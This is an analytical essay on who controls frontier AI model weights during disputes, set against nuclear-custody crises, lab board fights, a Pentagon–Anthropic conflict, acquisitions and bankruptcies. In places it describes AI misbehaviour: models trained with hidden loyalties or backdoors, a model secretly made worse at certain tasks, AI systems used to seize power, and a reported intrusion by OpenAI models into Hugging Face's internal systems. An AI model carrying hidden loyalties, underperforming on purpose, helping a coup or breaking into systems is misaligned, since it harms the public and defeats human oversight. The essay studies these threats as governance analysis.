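Several witnesses support the claim that de Gaulle changed the test date for political reasons, but historians are less sure what he wanted. In older accounts, he was keeping the bomb from the rebels. Tertrais thinks he mainly wanted to show who was in charge, and that the people at the site were more worried about its capture than he was. Pierre Messmer, who was defence minister at the time, said in 1992 that he knew of no rebel pressure to stop the test. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins rejected the whole story after talking to former French officials.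 Much of the evidence for the story comes from people recalling events decades later, but their accounts agree on the main points.

### Lop Nor during the Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao Zedong encouraged young radicals, the Red Guards, to attack officials he considered disloyal. Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to take over China's nuclear test site at Lop Nor unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Historians disagree on the details. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Mark Stokes describes an open threat in February 1967, while Tertrais's introduction mentions an indirect one around December 1966.

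Mao still had recognised authority, and Wang apparently wanted to influence him rather than replace him. A special unit under the national defence science commission had custody of the warheads and stored them in Qinghai, where a factory made them. Wang would therefore probably have captured only a test range and any device waiting there. He did not carry out the threat. Qinghai was no safer. Troops there killed 169 civilians in February 1967 while retaking a newspaper office from the Red Guards. The following month Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in the province and put the army in control of the weapons factory.

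Historians also dispute whether China's leaders authorised a test in October 1966, in which China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Stokes writes that radicals inspired the test and that it looked unauthorised to some. In *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, Kulacki (2015) rejects a very similar claim. He says that a meeting chaired by Zhou decided on the test in March 1966, before the Cultural Revolution began, and that Mao and Zhou then authorised it. The programme's leaders feared that Red Guards would delay the test by commandeering the train meant to carry the warheads. Kulacki has the better evidence, because the one article cited for the opposing claim describes a careful official decision. But his sources are mostly histories approved by the Chinese state, and the archives remain closed.

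In October 1969, Mao's defence minister and chosen successor, Lin Biao, put the army on higher alert, apparently without asking him. Stokes suggests that Mao may have feared Lin would take control of the nuclear weapons as well. China went on to keep most of its warheads in a central store, separate from the missiles and under the Communist Party's military commission. This makes the warheads harder for a rebel commander to seize, but they have to travel by rail or road before anyone can use them.

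### Reagan in hospital

On 30 March 1981 a gunman wounded President Reagan in Washington. While surgeons operated, Vice President George Bush was flying back from Texas, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House until Bush returned. Haig had no legal claim to the President's powers. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate came before him in the line of succession, and military orders went through the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Haig also said that no alert measures were under way, although Weinberger had raised the readiness of some bomber crews.

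Reagan's authentication card was missing too. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, it had ended up in an FBI evidence bag. The FBI couldn't have launched anything with it, because the card only helps to identify the President and the military still had the weapons. The greater danger was an attack while the President was unconscious and his cabinet disagreed about who was in charge. No attack came, and Bush was back that evening. The disagreement is unusually well documented because Richard Allen, the national security adviser, recorded the discussion in the White House Situation Room. The evidence about the card is weaker and comes from later accounts.

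### Gorbachev's isolation in August 1991

The Soviet Union had three portable launch consoles, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. On 18 August 1991 a group that included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB cut off all communications at Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they announced that an emergency committee had taken power. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Nikolai Sokov explains that when the system lost contact with the president's console, it gave the other two fuller powers. The conspirators didn't need to break any codes, because this procedure, meant for a nuclear war, worked in much the same way whether the president was dead or only cut off. Gorbachev regained control about 73 hours later, after the coup had failed.

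The commanders of the missile forces, the navy and the air force did not support the coup. Tertrais's introduction credits them with cutting the plotters off from the nuclear command network. Sokov doubts that they could have stopped an order, because the defence minister and the chief of the general staff could bypass them. He reports that the plotters raised the alert level on 19 August. Writing from memory in a blog post 20 years later, a former navigator said that his regiment in the Soviet Far East loaded nuclear weapons onto its aircraft that day, for the first time he could remember.

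Historians can't say whether the plotters could have launched a strike without warning of an enemy attack, because key details of the system are still secret. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, political scientists who comment on the case in the same book, think it plausible that they could have. Harm was perhaps unlikely because the plotters wanted to hold the country together and had no reason to start a war. Soon after the coup, the leaders' bodyguards moved from the KGB to a separate service. In December Yeltsin, then president of Russia, set up another agency for government communications, so that one person could no longer control both the bodyguards and the communications.

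### Ukraine's warheads, 1991–94

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Yeltsin held Gorbachev's console for authorizing nuclear launches. He was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by a special telephone before using nuclear weapons, but they could not stop him. A joint command formally reported to all the former Soviet republics in the new Commonwealth of Independent States, but in practice it reported to none of them.

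Custody moved to Ukraine as officers changed their allegiance. According to Sokov's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, about half the officers of a heavy bomber division swore loyalty to Ukraine in February 1992. Their commander said he had refused an order to move the bombers to Russia. The joint command told troops in Russia to swear loyalty to Russia and, supposedly by mistake, sent the same message to Ukraine. On 5 April, possibly in response, President Leonid Kravchuk placed all strategic forces in Ukraine under his defence ministry. Staff at two warhead stores took the Ukrainian oath in May, and the rest had followed by the end of 1993.

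Ukraine then had the warheads but not the codes to arm them. Moscow had also reportedly removed the flight data from the cruise missiles before the staff changed sides. These measures might not have kept Ukraine from using the weapons for long, since Russian experts estimated that it could gain operational control in nine months. A Ukrainian military study advised against keeping the weapons because of the cost of the industry needed to maintain and replace them. The United States also pressed Ukraine to give them up, and in 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia.

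The oaths and decrees are well documented, but Sokov can't tell whether Ukraine's leaders seriously wanted nuclear weapons or were using them to bargain. He treats reports that Ukraine was working on the codes as rumours.

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

In August 1974, as President Nixon faced impeachment, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from the President. Newspapers reported within weeks of Nixon's resignation that Schlesinger had taken precautions against orders that bypassed him, and he later confirmed the general account. No written instruction has come to light, and accounts differ on whether he was more worried about a nuclear launch or about Nixon using troops to stay in office. Nixon kept his legal authority until he resigned, but he gave no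 order that would have tested the arrangement, and the crews kept custody of the weapons throughout.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took a similar step on 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had phoned him to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then called together officers from the Pentagon's command centre. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write in *Peril* (2021) that he told them to follow the procedure whatever anyone said, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each of them confirm this. Milley told a Senate committee that September that he had only reviewed the existing rules, which include the chairman as an adviser, and had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command. Trump gave no nuclear order, so nobody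 knows what the officers would have done.

The transfer of nuclear authority on 20 January was more orderly. Trump flew to Florida that morning with an aide carrying one of the briefcases, while another aide waited with a second briefcase for Joe Biden at the Capitol. Under the Constitution, Trump's authority ended at noon. Former officials say that his codes stopped working and Biden's became valid at the same moment, so the distance between the briefcases did not matter. The exact procedure is secret. A fixed time and new codes would not settle a disagreement among officers about who had won the election.

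### Informal intervention as safeguard or breach

Defenders of Schlesinger and Milley point out that a president can order a nuclear strike within minutes, while lawfully removing one takes far longer. If no enemy attack is under way, a second conversation before launch does little harm and might prevent a catastrophe. Officers also have a duty to refuse illegal orders. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that this duty covers nuclear orders.

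Critics reply that voters chose the president and nobody gave these officials the power to judge his fitness. An official who can delay a reckless order can also delay a lawful one, and neither Congress nor the president can correct a secret arrangement. The Soviet plotters also claimed to be saving the country from a leader who could no longer govern, and announced that Gorbachev was ill. The commanders who opposed them were disobeying their own defence minister. Both the plotters and these commanders departed from the normal chain of command, so whether an intervention protects lawful government depends on facts that a junior officer may be unable to check.

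If Milley only reminded officers of an existing procedure, he did not breach the lawful chain of command. If he meant them to withhold a valid order until he agreed, he claimed a veto that the law does not give him. Schlesinger's reported instruction comes closer to a veto. In 2018, the political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman proposed a formal alternative. Before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary would have to certify that the order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was legal. This rule would slow a reckless president without leaving officers to improvise, though it would not help if the president had chosen both officials for their loyalty.

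### Warheads and model weights

These cases are only a partial guide to frontier AI, because nobody can copy a warhead. Ukraine could not keep copies of the warheads it sent to Russia, and both sides could check the serial numbers of the short-range weapons it returned in 1992. A warhead also needs a missile, an aircraft or another means of delivery, and the rebels in Algeria would have had to re-engineer the French device before using it anywhere else. A thief can copy unencrypted model weights without being noticed and needs no delivery system to use them.

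A short dispute could therefore do permanent damage. Gorbachev's return ended the plotters' control of the Soviet consoles after 73 hours. In that time, someone with access to a two-terabyte model could copy all of it at about 61 megabits per second, a speed many home internet connections can reach.

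## Unclear authority over a frontier AI lab

No rule establishes who may order an AI lab to copy, release or delete its model, as one does for American nuclear strikes. During a takeover, at least eight parties might try to give such orders.

The lab's engineers take direction from the chief executive, whom the board can dismiss. Investors may hold contracts that let them use the technology or block a sale. The cloud company that hosts the model can shut down the servers it runs on. The Defense Department can set terms as a customer, and the Commerce Department can restrict which foreigners receive the weights. A court can block any changes while it hears a case. Congress could also give a new national agency full legal authority over the model, but the agency might lack staff who know how to run it.

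Officials, labs and cloud providers appear to have improvised a decision when a dispute arose in June 2026 over the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The Trump administration has since drawn up a framework for AI models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A House bill would add another source of orders by letting the Department of Homeland Security require that the most powerful systems be slowed or stopped, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November.

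### Copying the weights to a government site

Suppose a defence official orders a lab to "copy the weights to a government site". At least six people have to act on the order, and each could stop it or get it wrong.

| Person | Could refuse by | Could comply wrongly by | Could act alone by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Asking for the legal basis and waiting for the board | Approving the copy after the board has voted against it | Making a private deal with the official |
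| Head of security | Withholding approval until someone verifies the order | Accepting a forged or withdrawn order | Locking everyone out, including the rightful holder |
| Engineer with access to the weights | Declining or resigning | Leaving a temporary copy behind | Making a private copy |
| Holder of the decryption key | Keeping the key back | Sending it by the same route as the files | Selling or destroying it |
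| Cloud company's staff | Insisting on instructions from the customer named in the contract | Opening a connection to the wrong address | Suspending the lab's account |
| Technician at the government site | Declining until the site is secure | Storing the files where too many people can reach them | Passing a copy to another agency |

These people can check whether a message came from the chief executive's account, but not whether the board dismissed the chief executive an hour ago. If they are unsure, waiting is usually safer, because they can still make a copy tomorrow but can't take one back. Their refusals only protect the model if the lab has separated their duties. If one engineer can reach both the weights and the key, that engineer can send out a copy even if the other five refuse.

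### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company behind ChatGPT, and it could legally remove him without asking investors or staff.

Altman had the staff's loyalty. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss him, also signed. Employees may also have had a financial motive, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

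Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. However, it ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres and had a licence to the technology. It offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft could carry on the work alone if OpenAI disappeared, because it had the rights, the people, the computing power and the data.

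OpenAI went through two interim chief executives before the board agreed to reinstate Altman, who was back within five days with a mostly new board. A law firm's review later found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

There is no public evidence that anyone copied or withheld the weights during the crisis. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had the people, the machines and a licence, while the board would have kept authority over a company that could barely operate.

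### American legal powers over a lab

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the government demand information, a power the Biden administration used to require safety-test reports from AI developers (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). It is less clear whether the Act could force a lab to hand over a model's weights or to retrain the model without its safeguards, which arguably means making a new product. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953.

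In an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. A disputed case followed in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* relays a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy considered using the Act to press the board to reinstate him. The Act gives no power to appoint a chief executive, but one unnamed source said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift production to military projects. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports a Pentagon official's statement that the conversations never happened. President Trump's direct lobbying of the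 board is better established. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the board reinstating Huang 11 days after he resigned. A government could influence who runs an AI lab in the same way, without any legal claim to the weights.

Emergency economic powers come mainly from a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the President can block dealings in property in which a foreign party has an interest. A lab with foreign investors might meet that condition. But the law exempts "informational materials", and a lab could argue that model weights qualify. Judges relied on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The President can confiscate only foreign property under this law, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. In February 2026 the Supreme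 Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs, so a lab could expect judges to read it narrowly.

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict who abroad may receive a model. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, says the department reportedly imposed them on two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026. The controls can delay a release, but they don't give the government a copy of the model. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. If they do, the controls would be easier to challenge.

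In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and in 1984 the Court held that a trade secret can count as such property. A government that copied a lab's weights might therefore owe compensation even though the lab kept the originals. The amount would be hard to settle, because a copy that stays secret costs the lab far less than one that leaks. Owners usually claim compensation after the taking, so this right would not stop the copying.

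The Cairo Review concludes that such obstacles make an outright takeover unlikely without a crisis. It predicts that the government will gain control gradually, through reporting rules, early access and military contracts, while the labs stay privately owned.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented conflict over who decides how a frontier model may be used arose between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. From March 2025 the department used versions of Anthropic's model Claude built for national security work, under a contract that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

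According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

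At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, but said Anthropic would continue to serve his department for up to six months. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal designation. That morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had justified it, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic's staff therefore had reason to think the department wanted to expel the company, keep using its model and sign a new deal.

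Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the President and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei has said that the military must make operational decisions and that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Michael told the court that Anthropic had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. If so, the company would have had some say in urgent operations, though only in the two areas it had ruled out. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage rules.

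Anthropic could not have enforced those rules by technical means. Once it delivers a model to the department's systems, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Whoever was right about the contract, the department had custody of the Claude models it already used. Anthropic's leverage was that it could decline to supply the next model.

The government had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted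 that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the statute covers a supplier's actions regardless of motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two rulings leave the department free to exclude Claude from its own work, while other agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).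 In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

### DOGE staff and federal security officials

Anthropic had lawyers and several months to argue its case, but in early 2025, security staff in federal agencies had to decide within hours whether to admit people from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit Trump had set up to cut spending. Elon Musk was its public face, but a White House official told a court that Musk did not work for DOGE and had no formal authority to make government decisions.

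At USAID, the foreign aid agency, two security officials refused to let DOGE staff into secure areas, reportedly because the staff lacked clearances. The administration put both officials on leave, and the DOGE staff got in. A DOGE spokesperson said nobody without a clearance had seen classified material. At the Treasury, David Lebryk, a senior career official, resisted giving Musk's allies access to the federal payment system. He retired at the end of January, and the Treasury Secretary approved the access.

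Some of those who cooperated made mistakes. The Treasury meant to give Marko Elez, a DOGE engineer, read-only access to its payment databases, but briefly gave him permission to change one of them. He also emailed unencrypted personal information to officials at another agency. In January 2026 the government told a court that DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration had shared data through an unapproved outside server. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the server.

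The administration argued that the President may choose who inspects his own agencies, and that officials who block his choice are obstructing an elected government. This is a reasonable argument about who gives orders, but it doesn't excuse sending files unencrypted. The USAID case is more worrying for an AI lab, because managers can take just an afternoon to replace a security officer who refuses an order, and the replacement will know that the last officer was removed for refusing.

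### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that whoever controls advanced AI during such a dispute might be able to take over a country. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, as several Soviet commanders did in 1991. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, their refusal would matter much less.

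The paper describes three dangers. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that openly obey one person. Developers could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to later models it helps build. A small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

The argument assumes that AI will match or surpass leading experts in these fields, that it will do what its controllers want, and that nobody else will have a comparable system or notice in time. Several companies usually have models of similar strength, which weakens the last assumption. The authors reply that a lab whose AI speeds up its own research could pull well ahead. Another objection is that a coup needs physical force, and armies test new equipment first and adopt it slowly. This objection is strong for the next few years,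 but weaker against a president who can order the army to hurry. The AI might also refuse or malfunction, though it would be unwise to rely on that.

The concern about hidden loyalties is harder to dismiss, and the Pentagon has raised a version of it. Michael's memo warned that Claude "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found nothing in the record to support this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. All of these models could still carry some risk. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, but tests might not reveal a well-hidden loyalty.

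### When a company defies the government

Hegseth's stated fear was the opposite, that a private company would overrule an elected government. A lab could do this by defying a valid court order, moving its weights abroad, or secretly making a model worse at tasks the lab disapproved of. Anthropic turned down contract terms, offered to help the department switch to another supplier, and sued, all of which a company may normally do. But if the armed forces depended on one lab for something no rival could supply, even a lawful refusal could stop an operation, and would look more like a veto.

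The two fears also call for different models. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including a head of state. The appeals court's September ruling lets the Defense Department treat restrictions trained into a model as a supply chain risk, even if the developer's motive is good. A lab that trains its models to refuse to help with a coup could therefore lose its military business, unless Congress or the contract specifies which refusals the government must accept.

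## Custody of model weights in acquisitions, hiring deals and bankruptcies

When one private company buys another, the contract usually settles who will have authority afterwards. It is often harder to tell who will have the weights, because that depends on the kind of deal.

In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the company itself, so the weights can stay on the same servers under a new owner. In an asset sale, the buyer acquires only listed items. The seller has to send the weights to the buyer and then delete its own copies, so for a time both have them. In a hiring deal, the staff leave, but the weights may stay with the smaller firm they left, which licenses them to the staff's new employer. In a bankruptcy, a trustee or a new team of managers controls the weights until a court approves a sale or a plan to keep the company going.

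### Buying the whole company

SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, bought the coding company Cursor that summer. Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026) reports that SpaceX would pay in shares and that Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Verdict (2026). Because Cursor was to become a subsidiary, the deal did not formally require its model weights to be moved.

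SpaceX and Cursor had been sharing machines and models for months before the acquisition. In April, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), SpaceX gained the right either to buy Cursor later in the year or to pay $10 billion for their work together. SpaceX also let Cursor use its chips, and SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a report that Cursor would train its next coding model on them. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX said in June that the two had been jointly training another model "for the past few months". Whoever runs a data centre can often reach the files in it, so SpaceX may well have had custody of some of Cursor's weights before it owned the company. The announcements do not specify who would have kept the joint model if SpaceX had chosen not to buy Cursor.

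Cursor also gave its customers access to other companies' models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, OpenAI proposed to cut Cursor off on 12 November and withheld new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and it could enforce that clause by switching off a service. If OpenAI had installed its weights on Cursor's own machines, it would have had to ask SpaceX to delete them and trust SpaceX's word that it had done so.

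In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says users share more than 3 million models there. Most belong to others, and anyone can download them, so theft matters less than tampering. An attacker who altered a popular model could reach everyone who downloads it. But Hugging Face also stores private models for customers, some of whom compete with Nvidia. The announcement promises that the platform will stay open to every cloud and chip, but doesn't mention the private models.

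Hugging Face's founders and all its staff plan to join Nvidia, according to DW, so the people who know its systems should still be there. DW also reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July. Marriott bought Starwood while an intruder was already inside Starwood's systems, so Nvidia has particular reason to look for any access left over from the July break-in before it connects the two companies' networks.

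### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own models for a chatbot called Pi. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Microsoft said that Inflection kept ownership of its models and could license them to others.

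Inflection then had the weights but few people who knew how to run them. Microsoft agreed to lend back some of the staff it had just hired, to support Inflection's new employees for a transition period. Microsoft engineers were therefore helping to run Inflection's systems, perhaps with access to its weights.

Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. A licence for that purpose doesn't require anyone to send files, though a licence to run Inflection's models would. The CMA found that Microsoft had access to all of Inflection's intellectual property for developing models and chatbots, but redacted the list of what this included, along with the price and the number of staff.

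Microsoft may have ended up with copies anyway. Inflection announced it would offer its latest model through Microsoft's cloud, among other routes. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters as part of the arrangements, and these may still have held files the previous user forgot to delete.

The CMA allowed the deal but ruled that it counted as a merger, because the team's know-how was the core of the business and any existing technology would soon go out of date without it. That ruling was about competition, but older weights still matter for security because they are useful to a thief for as long as they are better than what the thief already has.

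Google's August 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI left more of the firm intact. About 30 of its roughly 130 employees, including both founders, went to Google, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* reports that Google received a non-exclusive licence to the company's "current" language model technology, and that Character.AI's general counsel became interim chief executive. Capital Brief describes the licence as one-time. The wording suggests that Google has no right to models built later, but any weights it received in 2024 would keep working.

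Character.AI then stopped training frontier models because of the cost. It said it would make greater use of other firms' models alongside its own (quoted in Willison 2024). Such a firm has less reason to spend money guarding its old weights. Character.AI had been using Google's cloud before the deal, so Google may already have had some of the weights in its data centres. Neither company has said publicly whether any files changed hands.

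### Windsurf's three days

In July 2025 Google and Cognition divided Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that the deal failed partly because Microsoft, through its relationship with OpenAI, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology. On Friday 11 July, Google hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder and some of the researchers. Google paid about $2.4 billion for their compensation and a non-exclusive licence, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*. The following Monday, Cognition, a rival of Windsurf, announced that it was buying the rest of the company.

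In *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2025), lists Windsurf's intellectual property, product, brand and staff among what Cognition would acquire. He doesn't mention model weights, although Windsurf had launched its own SWE-1 models two months earlier, according to Verdict. The weights probably went to Cognition with the other intellectual property. It is not publicly known whether Google received a copy under its licence.

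SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) reports that most of Windsurf's 250 staff stayed. But that weekend Windsurf's head of business was running the company, and some of the people who knew its technology best had just left for a company that had licensed it. Cognition is very unlikely to have traced every copy of the weights in three days. It also waived the waiting periods on employees' shares for their work to date, which was generous but gave them less reason to stay. Within a month, Cognition had reportedly laid off about 30 of them and offered buyouts to the rest.

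Before each of these five deals, the smaller company employed the staff and controlled the weights, though some copies may have been on a partner's machines.

| Deal | Staff afterwards | Weights afterwards | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, 2024 | Almost all at Microsoft; some lent back | Inflection kept ownership; Microsoft had a licence | Whether Microsoft received the files |
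| Google–Character.AI, 2024 | About 30 at Google; about 100 stayed | Character.AI could still use them; Google had a licence | Whether Google received the files |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Founders and some researchers at Google; most at Cognition | Probably with Cognition; Google had a licence | Whether the licence covered the SWE-1 weights |
| SpaceX–Cursor, 2026 | At Cursor, under SpaceX | With Cursor, under SpaceX | Which machines hold copies, and who can reach them |
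| Nvidia–Hugging Face, agreed 2026 | Due to join Nvidia | Hugging Face would still store customers' models, under Nvidia | Who at Nvidia could reach private models |

### Selling a bankrupt lab

An American lab that ran out of money would probably file for chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. Its managers stay in charge, though creditors often insist on replacing them. Under chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells the company's assets. In either case, the filing immediately bars creditors from seizing the company's property. A cloud company that the lab owed money could not lawfully keep the weights as payment, even if they were on its servers.

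To sell the lab, the managers would usually find an opening bidder and ask the judge to approve rules for an auction. Other bidders would then inspect the business and make offers. The judge would approve the winning sale, and the buyer would take the assets free of most old claims. The inspection is risky because a competitor or a foreign agent could pose as a bidder to see the lab's secrets. Bidders can test a model over the internet, so the lab doesn't need to show them the weights.

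A bankruptcy judge looks for the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so a lower bid from a safer buyer can win, but creditors then recover less. Suppose one bidder offers $500 million and needs five months to build a secure site, while another offers $480 million and would take the weights next week. If the lab costs $10 million a month to run, waiting for the first bidder leaves creditors with $450 million, $30 million less than the quick sale. They would have good reason to object to the wait, because the harm from a later theft would fall mostly on other people.

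Managers could also sell the same weights several times. If one bidder offers $500 million for the only copy and three others would each pay $200 million for a non-exclusive licence with a copy, the licences bring in $100 million more. They also put the weights in three organisations, each with its own staff and security.

If a bankrupt company cancels a licence to its intellectual property, American law lets the licensee keep using the technology as it stood on the day of the filing, as long as it keeps paying. The licensee loses updates and support, but it can demand a copy of the technology if its contract entitled it to one. The rule covers trade secrets, so it would probably cover model weights. A company that bought a failed lab could therefore find that a competitor had the same model and a legal right to use it.

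### 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe held data on about 15 million customers when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025. Genetic data are like model weights because a buyer can copy them and nobody can retrieve the copies. The drug company Regeneron won an auction in May with an offer of $256 million. After another round of bidding, the judge approved a sale for $305 million to a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, about three months after the filing.

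More than two dozen states went to court to stop 23andMe from selling customers' data without their consent. An independent privacy ombudsman also advised the judge, as American law provides when a sale might break a company's privacy promises. In the final deal, 23andMe put the data into a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary's shares, to answer the objection that the data were passing to another company. Some states still objected. By then about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data.

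The 23andMe sale shows that a bankruptcy court can consider the interests of people who aren't creditors. The winning buyer paid the most and promised to honour the company's privacy policy, so the judge did not have to choose between privacy and money. The law has no equivalent of the privacy ombudsman for public safety, and nobody outside a lab could ask it to delete a dangerous model. A judge might hear from the government or appoint an expert, but only if somebody raised the issue in time.

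### Foreign buyers

The highest bidder for a lab might be foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, reviews deals that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business. It can also review smaller investments in companies that make critical technology, if the investor would gain a board seat or access to technical secrets. A full review can take about four months, including the President's decision. A bankruptcy judge's approval doesn't replace this review, so sellers tend to give less weight to a bid that CFIUS might delay or block.

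The battery maker A123 Systems filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese company, won the auction with a bid of about $257 million, and CFIUS approved the purchase in January 2013. A123 had sold its military contracts separately to an American company for about $2 million, which worked because the military business could operate on its own. A frontier lab's commercial and government customers may well use versions of the same model, so a foreign buyer of the commercial business would need a copy of the sensitive weights.

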